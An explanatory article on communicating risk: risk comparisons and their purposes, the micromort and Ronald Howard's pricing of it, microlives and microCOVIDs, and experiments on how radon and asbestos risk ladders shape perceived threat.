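# Micromorts, risk ladders and comparisons with everyday risks

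## What a risk comparison is for

A risk comparison sets one risk beside another so that the size of the first is easier to grasp. Doctors use them to explain operations, and companies use them when a factory's neighbours ask about its emissions. They are needed when one party knows a probability and another has to make a decision based on it. A surgeon, a factory manager or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf) may have to report that a proposed action carries a 1 in 50,000 chance of serious harm. The listener can follow the arithmetic and still not know whether to be alarmed, because little in daily life teaches people how 1 in 50,000 differs from 1 in 5,000.

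Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988) wrote a manual for plant managers, published by the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), an American trade body. In *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, they observed that most people have a solid grasp of how long 3 feet is, but not of how large a lifetime risk of 0.047 is. That figure means about 1 person in 21, which is a very large risk, but as a decimal it looks like almost nothing.

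Tiny risks can look big for the same reason. In an experiment described in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990), members of the public played jurors in the trial of a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. They were told that a pupil who spent three years there had an added lifetime risk of death of 0.23 in a million, or roughly 1 in 4.3 million. The thirty jurors who were given only that number rated the risk at 3.53 on average, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high), and 54% of them found the company guilty of exposing students and staff to unreasonable risk.

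*The Arithmetic of Risk*, Dobell's essay on Canadian public policy from about 1980, reports the argument that the mind treats all sufficiently small chances as the same. On this view, people find it hard to tell a one-in-a-million risk of death from a four-in-a-million risk, though the second kills four times as many people.

### Target risk, reference risk and exposure

The target risk is the one the audience has to decide about, which in the example is the 1 in 50,000 chance of serious harm from the proposed action. The reference risk is the better-known risk that the speaker sets beside it, such as the chance of dying in a car crash on a journey of a given length. Neither has a definite size until someone states the exposure, meaning the unit that the risk applies to, such as one operation, one mile, one year or one action. A 1 in 50,000 chance per action is small for someone who faces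 the action once, but it adds up to about 1 in 137 over a year for someone who faces it every day.

A risk comparison can easily leave out the exposure. In *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), a report for the US National Research Council, the Committee on Risk Perception and Communication criticised a published statement about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. According to the statement, living for 20 years above about 25 picocuries per litre can carry a risk at least as high as the 2% risk of dying in a car accident. The Committee objected that the statement did not give matching levels of exposure, ignored harms short of death and used a unit that few readers know.

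The missing detail about driving matters most. The 2% cannot be a yearly figure. A table in CMA's *Appendix B Tables List*, from the same manual for plant managers, gives a motor vehicle death rate of 240 per million Americans a year, which adds up to 1.8% over 75 years. The 2% must therefore refer to a lifetime of ordinary exposure to traffic. A reader who took it for a yearly risk would overstate the danger of the roads about eightyfold, and would overstate the danger of radon as well.

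Absolute risk is the chance itself, such as 1 in 50,000. Relative risk is the ratio between two chances. A change from 1 in 50,000 to 2 in 50,000 doubles the risk and adds one case for every 50,000 people. In their manual, Covello and colleagues offer model sentences to plant managers. One promises that new procedures will cut the risk from an air pollutant in half within a year. Another reports that the pollutant would raise the number of lung cancers in a community in a typical year from 500 to 500.15. If both sentences described the same plant, halving the risk would prevent 0.075 cases a year, or one case in about thirteen years. Covello and colleagues rank before-and-after comparisons among those that audiences accept most readily, but a listener who hears only "cut in half" doesn't learn how large the risk was to begin with.

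People can convey the absolute size of a risk with a unit, a scale or a single comparison. The unit is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, so a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying is 20 micromorts. The scale is the risk ladder, which runs from small risks at the bottom to large ones at the top, often with several reference risks marked. A single comparison, such as "about the risk of driving so many miles", is the shortest of the three but depends most on the speaker's judgement, since the listener gets only the one reference the speaker picked.

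### Size, priority and acceptance

A speaker may compare risks to convey how big one of them is, to rank several so as to decide which to reduce first, or to argue that people should accept one. The same sentence can serve any of these purposes, and speakers often fail to distinguish them. Slovic and colleagues regard putting a risk in perspective as a modest aim, but they complain that advocates of comparisons frequently go further and use them to set priorities and decide which risks are acceptable.

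There is some direct evidence that a comparison can convey the size of a risk. After the thirty jurors had answered, the experimenters showed them a table comparing the school's asbestos risk, 0.23 deaths per million, with other lifetime risks. The table gave 88,000 per million for smoking a pack a day for 20 years, 41 for chest X-rays, 11 for eating four tablespoons of peanut butter a day, and 4 for living in a brick house. Twenty-one of the thirty then lowered their rating of the asbestos risk, nobody raised it, and the average rating fell from 3.53 to 2.13.

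Only two jurors switched from guilty to not guilty. This may be partly because they were reluctant to change an answer they had already given, since only 30% found the company guilty in a separate group that saw the table and an expert witness's reassurance before deciding. Still, at least a few of the thirty jurors came to think the risk was smaller without thinking the company was any less to blame. That position is coherent, because the size of a risk is a separate question from whether somebody had the right to impose it.

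If comparisons are meant only to convey the size of a risk, some of them should alarm people. Covello and colleagues acknowledge that companies mostly use comparisons to reassure, and mostly about risks the companies consider too small to need further action. For a serious risk, the manual advises saying that it is serious and choosing comparisons that show it. A speaker who always compares a risk with larger ones probably has some aim other than helping people understand it.

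Deciding which risks to reduce first requires knowing what each reduction would cost as well as how large each risk is. Dobell reports that better highway engineering appeared to offer fewer deaths at $20,000 to $80,000 for each life saved. Standards for air travel implied spending at least ten times that amount per life, and some decisions about nuclear power, on one suggestion, implied around $6 billion. At $80,000 a life, $6 billion spent on roads would save 75,000 people, though there are surely not enough improvements available at that price. Even so, the difference is large enough that moving public money from nuclear safety to road safety would save more lives for the same spending.

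Dobell points out that people accept some risks in return for a benefit and seek out others as part of how they want to live, so there may be no reason to expect saving a life to cost the same whatever the danger. But he thinks some of the inconsistency may come from mistaken ideas about how likely different dangers are, and he doubts that public decisions should copy those mistakes when spending the money differently could save lives.

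Risk rankings can also cause disputes. In 1978 Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board published a study in which Herbert Inhaber compared the health risks of different ways of producing energy, for workers and the public, from mining fuel to managing waste. Inhaber ranked coal and oil as the riskiest. He judged the overall risk of nuclear power fairly low even compared with solar and wind, because he included the work of manufacturing solar and wind equipment and the conventional power stations needed as back-up. According to Dobell, the study went through two revisions that year, and the Board never published a planned third. The dispute was at least partly about what to include in the calculation, and better accounting could in principle narrow it.

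Better accounting does much less to settle disputes over acceptance, which cause most of the trouble with risk comparisons. The acceptability claim is the further claim that people ought to accept a risk because it is no larger than one they already accept. In the standard example, an official at a public meeting tells residents that a chemical plant's emissions are less dangerous than their drive to the meeting. Covello and colleagues explain that this enrages residents because they hear that logic requires them to accept the emissions, and that anyone who drives has given up the right to object. The official may have meant neither. According to the manual, whether an audience finds a reassuring comparison useful or misleading depends on whether the speaker seems to have decided in advance that the risk is acceptable.

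The Committee on Risk Perception and Communication similarly held that comparisons can help people understand unfamiliar magnitudes but cannot by themselves set an acceptable level of risk, because people also weigh factors such as dread and whether they chose the exposure. It judged a risk message successful if those concerned understood the issue better and were satisfied that they had adequate information, whether or not they came to share the speaker's opinion. By that standard, a comparison can succeed fully even if the residents remain just as opposed to the plant.

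### The early catalogues and the Rothschild dispute

Many of the first tables of everyday risks came out of the study of radiation and nuclear power. Slovic and colleagues cite F. D. Sowby's "Radiation and other risks", published in *Health Physics* in 1965, as an early recommendation to compare unrelated risks. Unrelated risks, such as those from factory emissions and driving, have different sources, cause different kinds of harm and involve different decisions. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* gave an American's yearly chance of death from various ordinary accidents, including 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles, 1 in 10,000 for falls and 1 in 2 million for lightning.

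*Risk* (Rothschild, 1978) brought the idea to a general audience. Lord Rothschild, a biologist and former government adviser, gave it as the BBC's Richard Dimbleby Lecture on 23 November of that year. *The Listener* printed the transcript, the BBC published a revised version as a booklet, and the *Wall Street Journal* reprinted the lecture the following May. Rothschild advised people not to panic about the risks that worry them until they had compared these with the risks that do not worry them but perhaps should.

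*Nature* replied with an editorial titled "Rothschild's numerate arrogance", which, Slovic and colleagues report, dismissed such comparisons as "the kindergarten of risk". Slovic and colleagues place the lecture, with Sowby's article, among the works that recommend comparisons as a way to decide which risks to ignore, which to worry about and how much reduction to seek. Rothschild's advice is sensible as a remark about attention, including the attention that some neglected danger may turn out to deserve, but it gives no reason to stop objecting to a risk merely because a larger one exists. By 1990 Slovic and colleagues had seen new data in which people rated one carefully worded comparison of unrelated risks fairly well, and they allowed that the criticism might have been misplaced where a speaker claims only to offer perspective.

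Catalogues of risks kept appearing after the editorial. *Catalog of risks* (Cohen and Lee, 1979) converted dozens of hazards into a common measure, loss of life expectancy. In the version that CMA reprinted, smoking shortened a man's life expectancy by 2,250 days, motor vehicle accidents by 207, coffee by 6 and diet drinks by 2. If all American electricity came from nuclear reactors, reactor accidents would shorten it by 2 days according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of the industry, and by 0.02 days according to the regulator. Although these estimates differ a hundredfold, both are lower than the figure for coffee. Cohen and Lee also listed measures that lengthen life, such as smoke alarms (10 days) and air bags (50), so readers could use the catalogue to set priorities as well as to get a sense of scale.

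Richard Wilson's list, from the same year, instead gives the amount of each activity that carries a one-in-a-million chance of death: 1.4 cigarettes, 6 minutes in a canoe, or 300 miles by car. The car figure does not fit the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure of one in 4,000 a year. That annual risk is 250 in a million, so at 300 miles for each one-in-a-million chance, the average American, infants included, would have had to travel 75,000 miles a year. Pedestrian deaths belong in the yearly total and not in a figure per mile travelled, but they made up only about a sixth of the deaths, too few to explain the gap. At least one of the two figures must be badly wrong, and a reader who had seen only one of them could not have noticed.

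In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) collected tables of risk comparisons for its plant managers. It told them that most such tables were compiled to make a particular point, and that later authors who copy a number tend to drop the qualifications in the original publication. Below each table it printed the warning "Use of data in this table for risk comparison purposes can damage your credibility".

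## Expressing a risk of death in micromorts

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The risk of an activity in micromorts is the number of deaths it caused divided by the number of exposures, multiplied by a million.

Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010) give the example of a general anaesthetic in *Understanding uncertainty*, an article in the online mathematics magazine Plus. Doctors usually quote a risk of one death per 100,000 operations from the anaesthetic itself, leaving aside the surgery. Multiplying 1/100,000 by a million gives 10, so the anaesthetic carries a risk of 10 micromorts per operation.

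The risk of dying in a parachute jump is easy to work out because national associations count both deaths and jumps. The United States Parachute Association counted 413 deaths in about 48.6 million jumps between 2000 and 2016, or 8.5 micromorts a jump. Its British counterpart counted 41 deaths in about 4.9 million jumps between 1994 and 2013, or 8.4 micromorts a jump. A larger number of micromorts always means a larger risk, whereas a larger number in the "1 in" form means a smaller one. For example, an American jump, at 1 in 118,000, is less risky than an anaesthetic, at 1 in 100,000.

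The British government publishes yearly counts of road deaths and estimates of traffic. Its figures for Great Britain in 2024 work out at one death for about every 370 million miles by car, so travelling 370 miles by car carries a risk of one micromort. Travelling 8.8 miles by motorcycle carries the same risk.

### Choosing the exposure

Which activity looks more dangerous can depend on whether risk is measured per mile, hour, trip or year. The table below converts the British figures for 2024 to risk per hour, assuming that people walk at 3 miles an hour, cycle at 10, and drive or ride a motorcycle at 30.

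| Way of travelling | Miles per micromort | Micromorts per 100 miles | Micromorts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 8.8 | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| Walking | 30 | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| Bicycle | 44 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| Car | 370 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Walking is more dangerous than cycling per mile, but cycling is more than twice as dangerous per hour because a cyclist covers much more ground. Walking is about twelve times as dangerous as driving per mile, but only slightly more dangerous per hour.

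The right unit depends on what the traveller is deciding. A two-mile errand is the same distance on foot or by bicycle, so the traveller should compare the risk of the whole trip, which is 0.07 micromorts walking and 0.05 cycling. Someone who wants an hour's exercise should compare the risk per hour, which is lower for walking. These figures count only deaths in collisions, so they leave out any effect of the exercise on the heart. Because the ranking changes with the unit, a speaker can use accurate numbers to make cycling look either safer or more dangerous than walking.

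A yearly figure also depends on how often people do the activity. Among American scuba divers insured with the Divers Alert Network, about 165 in a million died diving each year between 2000 and 2006, but the risk of a single dive was about 5 micromorts. The yearly figure describes people who dive often, so it would greatly overstate the risk for a tourist who plans to dive once.

### Adding micromorts up

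Micromorts are appealing partly because people can add them. Ten jumps at 8.5 micromorts each come to about 85 micromorts, and this approximation is very good when the total is small.

If one exposure kills with probability p, the chance of surviving it is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n such exposures is (1 − p)^n. The exact chance of dying in one of them is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. Someone who faces one micromort every day for 50 years has 18,250 exposures. Simple addition gives a risk of 18,250 micromorts, or 1.825%, while the exact formula gives 1.81%.

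Adding micromorts overstates the total risk because it counts the danger of later exposures even for people whom an earlier one has already killed. The relative error grows with the sum, from about a hundredth at 2% to about a tenth at 20%. A million exposures at one micromort each add up to 100%, which would mean certain death, but the exact formula gives 63%.

Both calculations also assume that surviving one exposure doesn't change the estimated risk of the next, which can be wrong. Suppose that a few patients had an undetected condition that would kill them during their first anaesthetic, and that everyone else was perfectly safe. The average would still be 10 micromorts per operation, but a patient who had survived one anaesthetic would face no risk from another, so adding 10 micromorts for each operation would overstate the risk.

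### Howard's unit and its price

Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, introduced the micromort, but writers disagree about when. Spiegelhalter and Pearson date it to the 1970s, Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* to 1980, and others to 1979.

The word micromort was in print by 1980 and may have appeared in a study Howard finished in December 1979, but the evidence for the unit goes back no further. Howard defined the word in "On Making Life and Death Decisions", a chapter in a 1980 book on risk that Howard and Matheson (1984) later reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard (1980), in *The Theory and Application of Decision Analysis*, a report to the American defence agency that helped to fund the work, lists the chapter as in press at the end of January 1980. The report also gives the abstract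 of the longer 1979 study, which describes the same theory but speaks of a "small-risk value of life" and does not use the word micromort. Howard had lectured on the subject as early as October 1978, which may be why some writers date the word to the 1970s.

Writers often credit Howard with the popular list of things that each carry one micromort, such as smoking 1.4 cigarettes, but his chapter contains no such list. The popular list probably comes from Wilson's *Analyzing the daily risks of life* (1979).

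Howard converted the American accident statistics for 1966 into micromorts. He got 270 micromorts per person per year for motor vehicles and 100 for falls. The motor vehicle figure is close to the 250 a year in the *Reactor Safety Study*, which suggests that Wilson's figure of one micromort per 300 miles by car was the mistaken one.

Howard wanted the unit to put a price on small risks. He asked readers to imagine a black pill that kills instantly and painlessly with some known probability, and to say how much someone would have to pay them to swallow it. His main example was a 25-year-old man who could spend $20,000 a year beyond what he needed to survive. Howard combined the man's spending and length of life into a measure of worth, w = c × (l/L)², where c is yearly spending, l is the number of years he goes on to live and L is the number he expects. Because of the square, the man would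 want 2% more spending to make up for a life 1% shorter.

To allow for the man's dislike of gambling, Howard then turned worth into utility with the formula u = −e^(−w/6000). A man with this attitude would be roughly indifferent between his present $20,000 a year and an even chance of $17,000 or $26,000. If he dies at once, w is 0 and u is −1. With unlimited money, u approaches 0 but never exceeds it. Howard assumed the man would use any payment to buy an annuity, a fixed income for life, and then looked for the payment that made taking the pill as attractive as refusing it.

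The man would require $243 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. The payment he requires rises in proportion to the risk up to about 1 in 100 and then climbs much faster. Because money can raise his utility only so far, he will refuse any sum once the chance of death passes about 10%. He would therefore refuse to play Russian roulette, where the chance is 1 in 6.

Howard also asked what the man would pay for a white pill that removes a risk he already faces, such as that of an operation. Even to avoid certain death he could pay no more than he had, which Howard put at $363,000, the cost of an annuity of $20,000 a year. For small risks, though, he would pay the same to remove a micromort as he would demand to accept one, $2.43. Howard thought this price would apply up to about 1,000 micromorts, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.

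At $2.43 a micromort, the man would pay up to $656 a year to eliminate his risk of death from motor vehicles and up to $243 to eliminate his risk from falls. Howard concluded that a car safety measure costing him $1,000 a year would be a bad purchase even if it worked perfectly.

Howard could have multiplied his price of $2.43 per micromort by a million and used a "value of life" of $2.43 million. He explained in a 1984 paper that he preferred the smaller unit because people who hear that a man's life is worth $2.43 million tend to conclude that he ought to let someone kill him for that sum. That doesn't follow, since the price he would want per micromort rises steeply as the risk grows. Howard admitted that the change of unit was only cosmetic, but thought it was still worth making.

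The price of a micromort varies from person to person. Participants in Howard's class exercises gave values equivalent to between $1 and $50 a micromort, and in his model the price rises in proportion to spending. The price also depends on the simplifying assumption about annuities. *A Prescriptive Model for Health Safety and Consumption Decisions* (2022) drops that assumption and lets people borrow and save as their health and income change, so their spending generally varies over their lives.

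Howard insisted that only the person at risk, or an agent they have chosen, may set the price. When a county health commissioner at the symposium told him she often had to make such judgements on behalf of taxpayers, he said he didn't like the idea of health commissions making decisions about his life. He also said he hoped nobody would use his method for public policy. Public bodies nonetheless put prices on small risks. In 2011 the US Department of Transportation valued each prevented death at $6.2 million, or $6.20 a micromort.

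Companies do the same. In another chapter of Howard and Matheson's collection, P. A. Owen and S. B. Engle adapt a real case in which a company had to decide whether to replace asbestos insulation in a plant with 2,000 workers. Leaving the insulation alone would cause an expected 0.143 deaths from lung cancer for each year of exposure, or about 72 micromorts per worker. Replacing it would cost about $5 million more. Owen and Engle concluded that replacement made sense if the company would spend at least $5 to spare a worker one micromort. They found that many companies were willing to spend between $1 and $10.

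### Microlives and microCOVIDs

The micromort suits dangers that kill at once. A parachutist who lands safely faces no further risk from that jump, whereas a cigarette does its damage over decades. Spiegelhalter proposed the microlife for slow harms like this. The website Understanding Uncertainty defines it as 30 minutes of life expectancy. The length is based on a 22-year-old man in the UK, who can expect to live about another 57 years, or roughly a million half-hours.

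Howard calculated that doubling a 25-year-old man's chance of death in every future year, which some people considered equivalent to heavy smoking, would cut his remaining life expectancy from 46.2 years to 38.4. Spread over those 38.4 years, the loss is nearly five hours, or about ten microlives, per day.

A microlife is an average loss across many people, most of whom will lose much more or much less. The extra risk from smoking applies in every year, and some smokers die in middle age. A questioner at the symposium had assumed something like a normal life with the last few years removed. Howard replied that this belief lets people think smoking will hurt them only when they are too old to enjoy anything else.

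Micromorts can be converted to microlives, and back, for someone whose life expectancy is known. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 57 years shortens life by half an hour on average, so for the 22-year-old one micromort equals one microlife. For someone with ten years left, a micromort is a loss of about five minutes, or a sixth of a microlife. Counting micromorts gives the deaths of young and old people equal weight, while counting microlives gives more weight to the deaths of the young. Which is better is partly a moral question, and people can answer it without noticing when they choose a unit.

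The microCOVID Project, a website that a group of friends in California launched in 2020, applied the idea to infection. One microCOVID is a one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID-19. A one-in-a-million chance of any stated event is called a microprobability, so the microCOVID and the micromort are both microprobabilities. Users described a planned activity, including how many people would be there and whether they would wear masks, and the calculator estimated its risk in microCOVIDs. They could then set themselves a budget, such as 10,000 a year, which allows a 1% chance of infection and leaves about 200 a week for seeing friends or going to the shops.

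A budget like this works because small probabilities nearly add up, and it spares people from judging each outing in isolation. But it limits the chance of infection, and an infection was far more dangerous for some users than for others. Based on estimates from December 2020, the risk of death from an infection was about 100 micromorts for a 25-year-old and 46,000 for a 75-year-old. A 1% chance of infection therefore meant about 1 micromort for the younger person and 460 for the older one.

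### Limits of the unit

Age matters for many other risks too. After Howard's talk, E. V. Anderson, from the insurance brokers Johnson and Higgins, pointed out that about 90% of people who die from falls are 65 or over, so the figure for falls did not apply to a 20-year-old. Howard agreed. If that share held in 1966 and nine in ten Americans were then under 65, people under 65 faced about 11 micromorts a year from falls, not 100. The 25-year-old in Howard's example should then have been willing to pay less than $30 a year to avoid that risk, not $243.

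Howard said people should adjust the average to fit what they know about themselves, but warned that everybody thinks he is a better driver than everybody else. Statistics for narrower groups, such as drivers of a given age, are safer to rely on than a guess about one's own skill, but they are based on fewer deaths and so are less precise than the overall average.

Micromort figures also describe past risks, and they can stay in use after those risks have changed. Howard (1989), in *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, put the risk from motor vehicles at about 270 micromorts a year, the same figure he had calculated from deaths in 1966. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's manual, published a year earlier, gave 240. The difference is small, but readers of Howard's article would have taken 270 to be the risk in 1989.

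A new activity has too few past exposures to measure a small risk of death directly. If nobody has died in the first 10,000 uses of a new treatment, the risk could still easily be 100 micromorts per use, since there would be a 37% chance of seeing no deaths at that level. About three million exposures without a death are needed to be 95% confident that the risk is below one micromort. A figure of one micromort for something new is therefore nearly always an estimate from a model or from a similar activity.

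Micromorts measure only the risk of death. In a 1989 article on medical decisions, Howard proposed using microprobabilities for other outcomes too, such as blindness or amputation. His 1984 paper had already suggested a way to price them, by asking people what fraction of their remaining years they would accept in normal health in exchange for living all of those years with the disability. If the answer is a tenth, as Howard supposed for total paralysis, the 25-year-old's price for a one-in-a-million chance of the disability is $2.33, almost as high as for death. If the answer is half, the price is 93 cents. This makes it possible to compare different harms, but people have to imagine life with a disability they have never had, and they may do so inaccurately.

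It is also unclear how well lay people understand the unit. Howard's chapter reports no test of this. When M. G. Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University asked whether Howard planned to try his technique on a significant sample of people, Howard mentioned only the class exercises, which measured what people would pay, not what they understood. Another listener said he couldn't use the method because he hadn't understood a word of the talk, though he also admitted that he disagreed with it.

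The closest thing to a test is the asbestos experiment by Slovic and colleagues. The jurors were in effect judging a risk of 0.23 micromorts, and on average they rated it lower after seeing other risks per million. The experimenters never used the word "micromort", so the result doesn't show whether the word itself helps. It does suggest that a count per million means little to people until they can compare it with other counts.

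## Drawing a risk ladder

A risk ladder shows readers several reference risks at once. Much of the research on ladders concerns radon. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not regulate the air inside people's houses, so it relied on householders to test for the gas and decide whether to pay for repairs. It funded experiments on how to explain the test results from the late 1980s onward.

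### The parts of a radon chart

EPA's own chart, in its booklet *A Citizen's Guide to Radon*, lists radon levels in picocuries per litre (pCi/L), a measure of the radioactivity in the air. Beside each level is the number of people in 1,000 who could get lung cancer from a lifetime of exposure at that level, followed by a reference risk and some advice. Radon is far more dangerous to smokers, so EPA publishes one chart for them and another for people who have never smoked.

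The table below combines four rows from the two charts. The figures for smokers come from the EPA's website and the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Risk Comparison Charts*. The others come from a version that the State of Oregon reprinted.

| Radon level (pCi/L) | Lung cancers per 1,000 smokers | Lung cancers per 1,000 people who never smoked | Reference risk for people who never smoked | Advice |
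|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 260 | 36 | 35 times the risk of drowning | Fix your home |
| 10 | 150 | 18 | 20 times the risk of dying in a fire | Fix your home |
| 4 | 62 | 7 | The risk of dying in a car crash | Fix your home |
| 1.3 (average indoor level) | 20 | 2 | None | Further reduction is difficult |

EPA recommends repairs at its action level of 4 pCi/L and suggests that people consider repairs between 2 and 4 pCi/L. The smokers' chart also advises smokers to stop smoking, whatever their radon reading.

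The risk numbers all use a denominator of 1,000 and assume lifetime exposure, so readers can compare any two of them directly. In a summary of its updated risk estimates, however, EPA mixed denominators, giving the risk at 20 pCi/L as 36 out of 1,000 for people who never smoked and 26 out of 100 for current smokers. A hurried reader could easily conclude that smokers had the lower risk.

The column of reference risks is harder to use. An older version of the smokers' chart, in EPA's *Radon Risk Comparison Charts*, gave 100 times the risk of drowning as the comparison for 20 pCi/L, 100 times the risk of dying in a home fire for 10 pCi/L, and 100 times the risk of dying in an airplane crash for 4 pCi/L. The multiple was the same at all three levels, although the risk of lung cancer fell from 135 in 1,000 to 29 in 1,000. In the current version, the multiples at the top three levels do fall with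 the radon level, from 250 to 200 to 30. But a multiple helps only readers who already know roughly how likely people are to drown or die in a fire, and the charts have no column for those risks.

EPA's revision also roughly doubled its risk estimates for smokers. At 4 pCi/L, the estimate rose from 29 in 1,000 to 62 in 1,000. The levels stayed in the same places on the chart, so a smoker who looked only at a reading's position would not have noticed the change.

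### The ends and the scale

Anyone who draws a ladder has to decide where it stops. Suppose a householder's reading is 10. On a linear ladder, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, that reading is a quarter of the way up if the ladder runs from 0 to 40 and three quarters of the way up if it stops at 13.3, though both ladders are accurate.

On a logarithmic ladder, equal distances stand for equal multiples. A ladder from 0.1 to 1,000 has four tenfold steps, with marks at 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, so 10 is halfway up.

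EPA's chart follows neither rule because it gives one row to each of its seven levels (0.4, 1.3, 2, 4, 8, 10 and 20). The gap between 8 and 10 therefore looks the same as the gap between 10 and 20. The action level of 4 falls in the middle row, but it would be a fifth of the way up a linear ladder from 0 to 20 and about three fifths of the way up a logarithmic ladder from 0.4 to 20.

The main reason to use a logarithmic scale is that risks vary so widely. On a linear ladder one metre high, with certainty at the top, a risk of 1 in 50,000 would be 0.02 mm from the bottom and a risk of 1 in 5,000 would be 0.2 mm from it, so nobody could tell them apart.

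John Paling, a consultant who wrote about explaining risks to patients, set out probabilities along a line on which each equal step multiplies the risk by ten. Doctors can mark the risk of a treatment on this line, called the Paling scale, beside more familiar risks. A scale of this kind from 1 in a million to certainty has six steps. If it were a metre long, 1 in 50,000 would be 22 centimetres from the low end and 1 in 5,000 would be 38 centimetres, so both would be easy to see.

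Readers probably can't judge relative size on such a scale, though. The mark for 1 in 5,000 is less than twice as far along as the mark for 1 in 50,000, but the risk is ten times as large. Halving a risk moves its mark by only 5 centimetres wherever it starts, so a treatment that prevents half of all deaths may seem hardly to matter. Readers who know how logarithms work can correct for this, but someone designing a chart for patients or householders can't assume that they do. Researchers at Cambridge who tested ways of showing people their own risk from COVID-19 favoured a linear scale.

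A logarithmic scale also has no zero, so the designer has to choose the bottom as well as the top. If the metre-long scale started at 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in a million, the mark for 1 in 50,000 would move from 22 to 41 centimetres above the bottom.

### The location effect

In *High Risk or Low*, Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994) ran two experiments with New Jersey homeowners to test whether the height of a risk on a ladder affects how people see it. Each homeowner imagined that a test had found a particular level of radon or asbestos at home, read a brochure that explained the risk with a ladder, and then filled in a questionnaire. The same level appeared a quarter of the way up the ladder for some homeowners and three quarters of the way up for others.

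In both experiments, people felt more threatened when their level was higher on the ladder, but the effect on their intention to act was statistically significant in only one. Being assigned a larger risk also made people feel more threatened and more inclined to act, so they were not responding to position alone.

The researchers also varied the units. Some people learned that their home had 15 asbestos fibres per litre of air, and others that it had 450 per cubic foot, which is roughly the same concentration. People given the number that was thirty times larger were not more alarmed, and it made no difference whether the hazard was radon or asbestos. The height of the level on the page did affect people's judgement.

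Baker's (1995) master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *How Location and an Action Standard on a Risk Ladder*, reproduces one of the ladders from this research. It has nine levels of asbestos, from 0.3 to 60 fibres per litre, and each is about twice the one below, so the scale is roughly logarithmic. A level of 15 is three quarters of the way up. To put 15 a quarter of the way up with the same spacing, the ladder would have to run from about 4 to about 1,000, with a top level about sixteen times the original.

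*Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* (1998), a later article from the same line of research, reports that moving a level from a quarter to three quarters of the way up the ladder increased perceived threat about as much as doubling the actual risk. This is a modest effect for such a large change to the ladder, but it still matters because it can result from a designer's choice about layout.

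Baker repeated the test with 78 Air Force employees who were attending courses at the institute. He replaced asbestos with an imaginary mineral called fibronite, in case people already had opinions about asbestos. He measured perceived threat by adding up answers to four questions about how likely harm was, how serious the risk was, and how concerned and how frightened the person would be. The total could range from 4 to 23. People whose level was three quarters of the way up the ladder scored 15.4 on average, compared with 12.9 for those a quarter of the way up.

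Most of the participants were men. On average, participants had at least a college degree, so the effect is not confined to people who have trouble with charts. Like the New Jersey homeowners, they were judging an invented hazard in an imaginary home. Someone with a real test result might study the numbers longer and rely less on the picture, but these experiments can't show whether that happens.

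### Does a ladder help?

A second thesis from the same institute, *How the Presence of a Risk Ladder, Time Interval Comparison* (Dinzart, 1997), compared a ladder with a written statement of the same facts, whereas Baker had compared ladders with one another. Dinzart asked 112 Air Force employees to imagine a fibronite level of 120 fibres per litre, which was exactly halfway up the ladder. The average threat score was 14.8 among those who saw the ladder and 16.9 among those who only read the statement.

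Dinzart recommended ladders to narrow the gap between expert and public opinion. But the ladder made people less worried about 120 fibres per litre, where the risk was 25 deaths in 1,000 people, or 25,000 micromorts. That level was forty times the action level of 3 fibres per litre shown on another of the asbestos charts, which came from EPA's rule for schools and public buildings, so people had not obviously moved closer to the experts. The most likely explanation is that the top of the ladder showed a risk of 400 in 1,000, which made 25 in 1,000 look moderate. The same ladder would probably have made people more worried about a level near the top.

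In *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation*, a chart did move people's perceptions of risk in both directions. The researchers sent homeowners a short news story about radiation in a neighbourhood and asked them to imagine living there, and 1,402 returned completed questionnaires. In one story, the reader's home had 8 pCi/L of natural radon, with a lifetime lung cancer risk of 40 in 1,000. In another, somebody had illegally used sand contaminated with nuclear waste to make concrete for the foundations, and residents had reason to distrust the official in charge. The level there was only 0.002 pCi/L, with a risk of 1 in 100,000.

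Some homeowners got only these numbers. Others also got a chart with a linear ladder from 0 to 10 pCi/L. It showed the cancer risk at eleven levels, EPA's action level, the risks of three other causes of death for reference, and comparisons with normal background radiation. A red arrow stamped on the chart pointed to the homeowner's own radon level.

The risk in the radon story was 4,000 times the risk in the nuclear waste story. Among people who got only the numbers, the average threat score was 13.9 for radon and 12.6 for nuclear waste, a difference that could be due to chance. With the chart, the score for radon rose to 15.8 and the score for nuclear waste fell to 10.4. The chart also made people less inclined to spend money or move house because of the nuclear waste, but it did not significantly change what they planned to do about radon.

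These results are the best evidence that a chart can bring people's reactions closer to the size of the risk, even when they are angry, but they do not show which part of the chart has this effect. Other homeowners were given no chart and no estimate of their cancer risk. They were told only that their level was 20 times higher than normal background radiation, or 200 times lower, and they reacted about as strongly as those who saw the chart. The chart's comparisons with background radiation might therefore account for most of its effect.

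The position of the arrow might also account for some of it. A level of 8 stood four fifths of the way up because the ladder stopped at 10. On a linear ladder that stopped at 20, the top level on EPA's own chart, it would have stood two fifths of the way up. The arrow for 0.002 pointed just above the bottom, which made it very clear that the amount was tiny, but the ladder could not have shown the difference between 0.002 and 0.0002.

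### Smoking as a reference risk

Many radon and asbestos ladders use cigarettes as the reference risk. On the asbestos ladder that Baker reproduced, 30 fibres per litre is as risky as smoking two and a half cigarettes a day. *Radon by the Numbers*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, equates 4 pCi/L of radon with 8 cigarettes a day or 200 chest X-rays a year.

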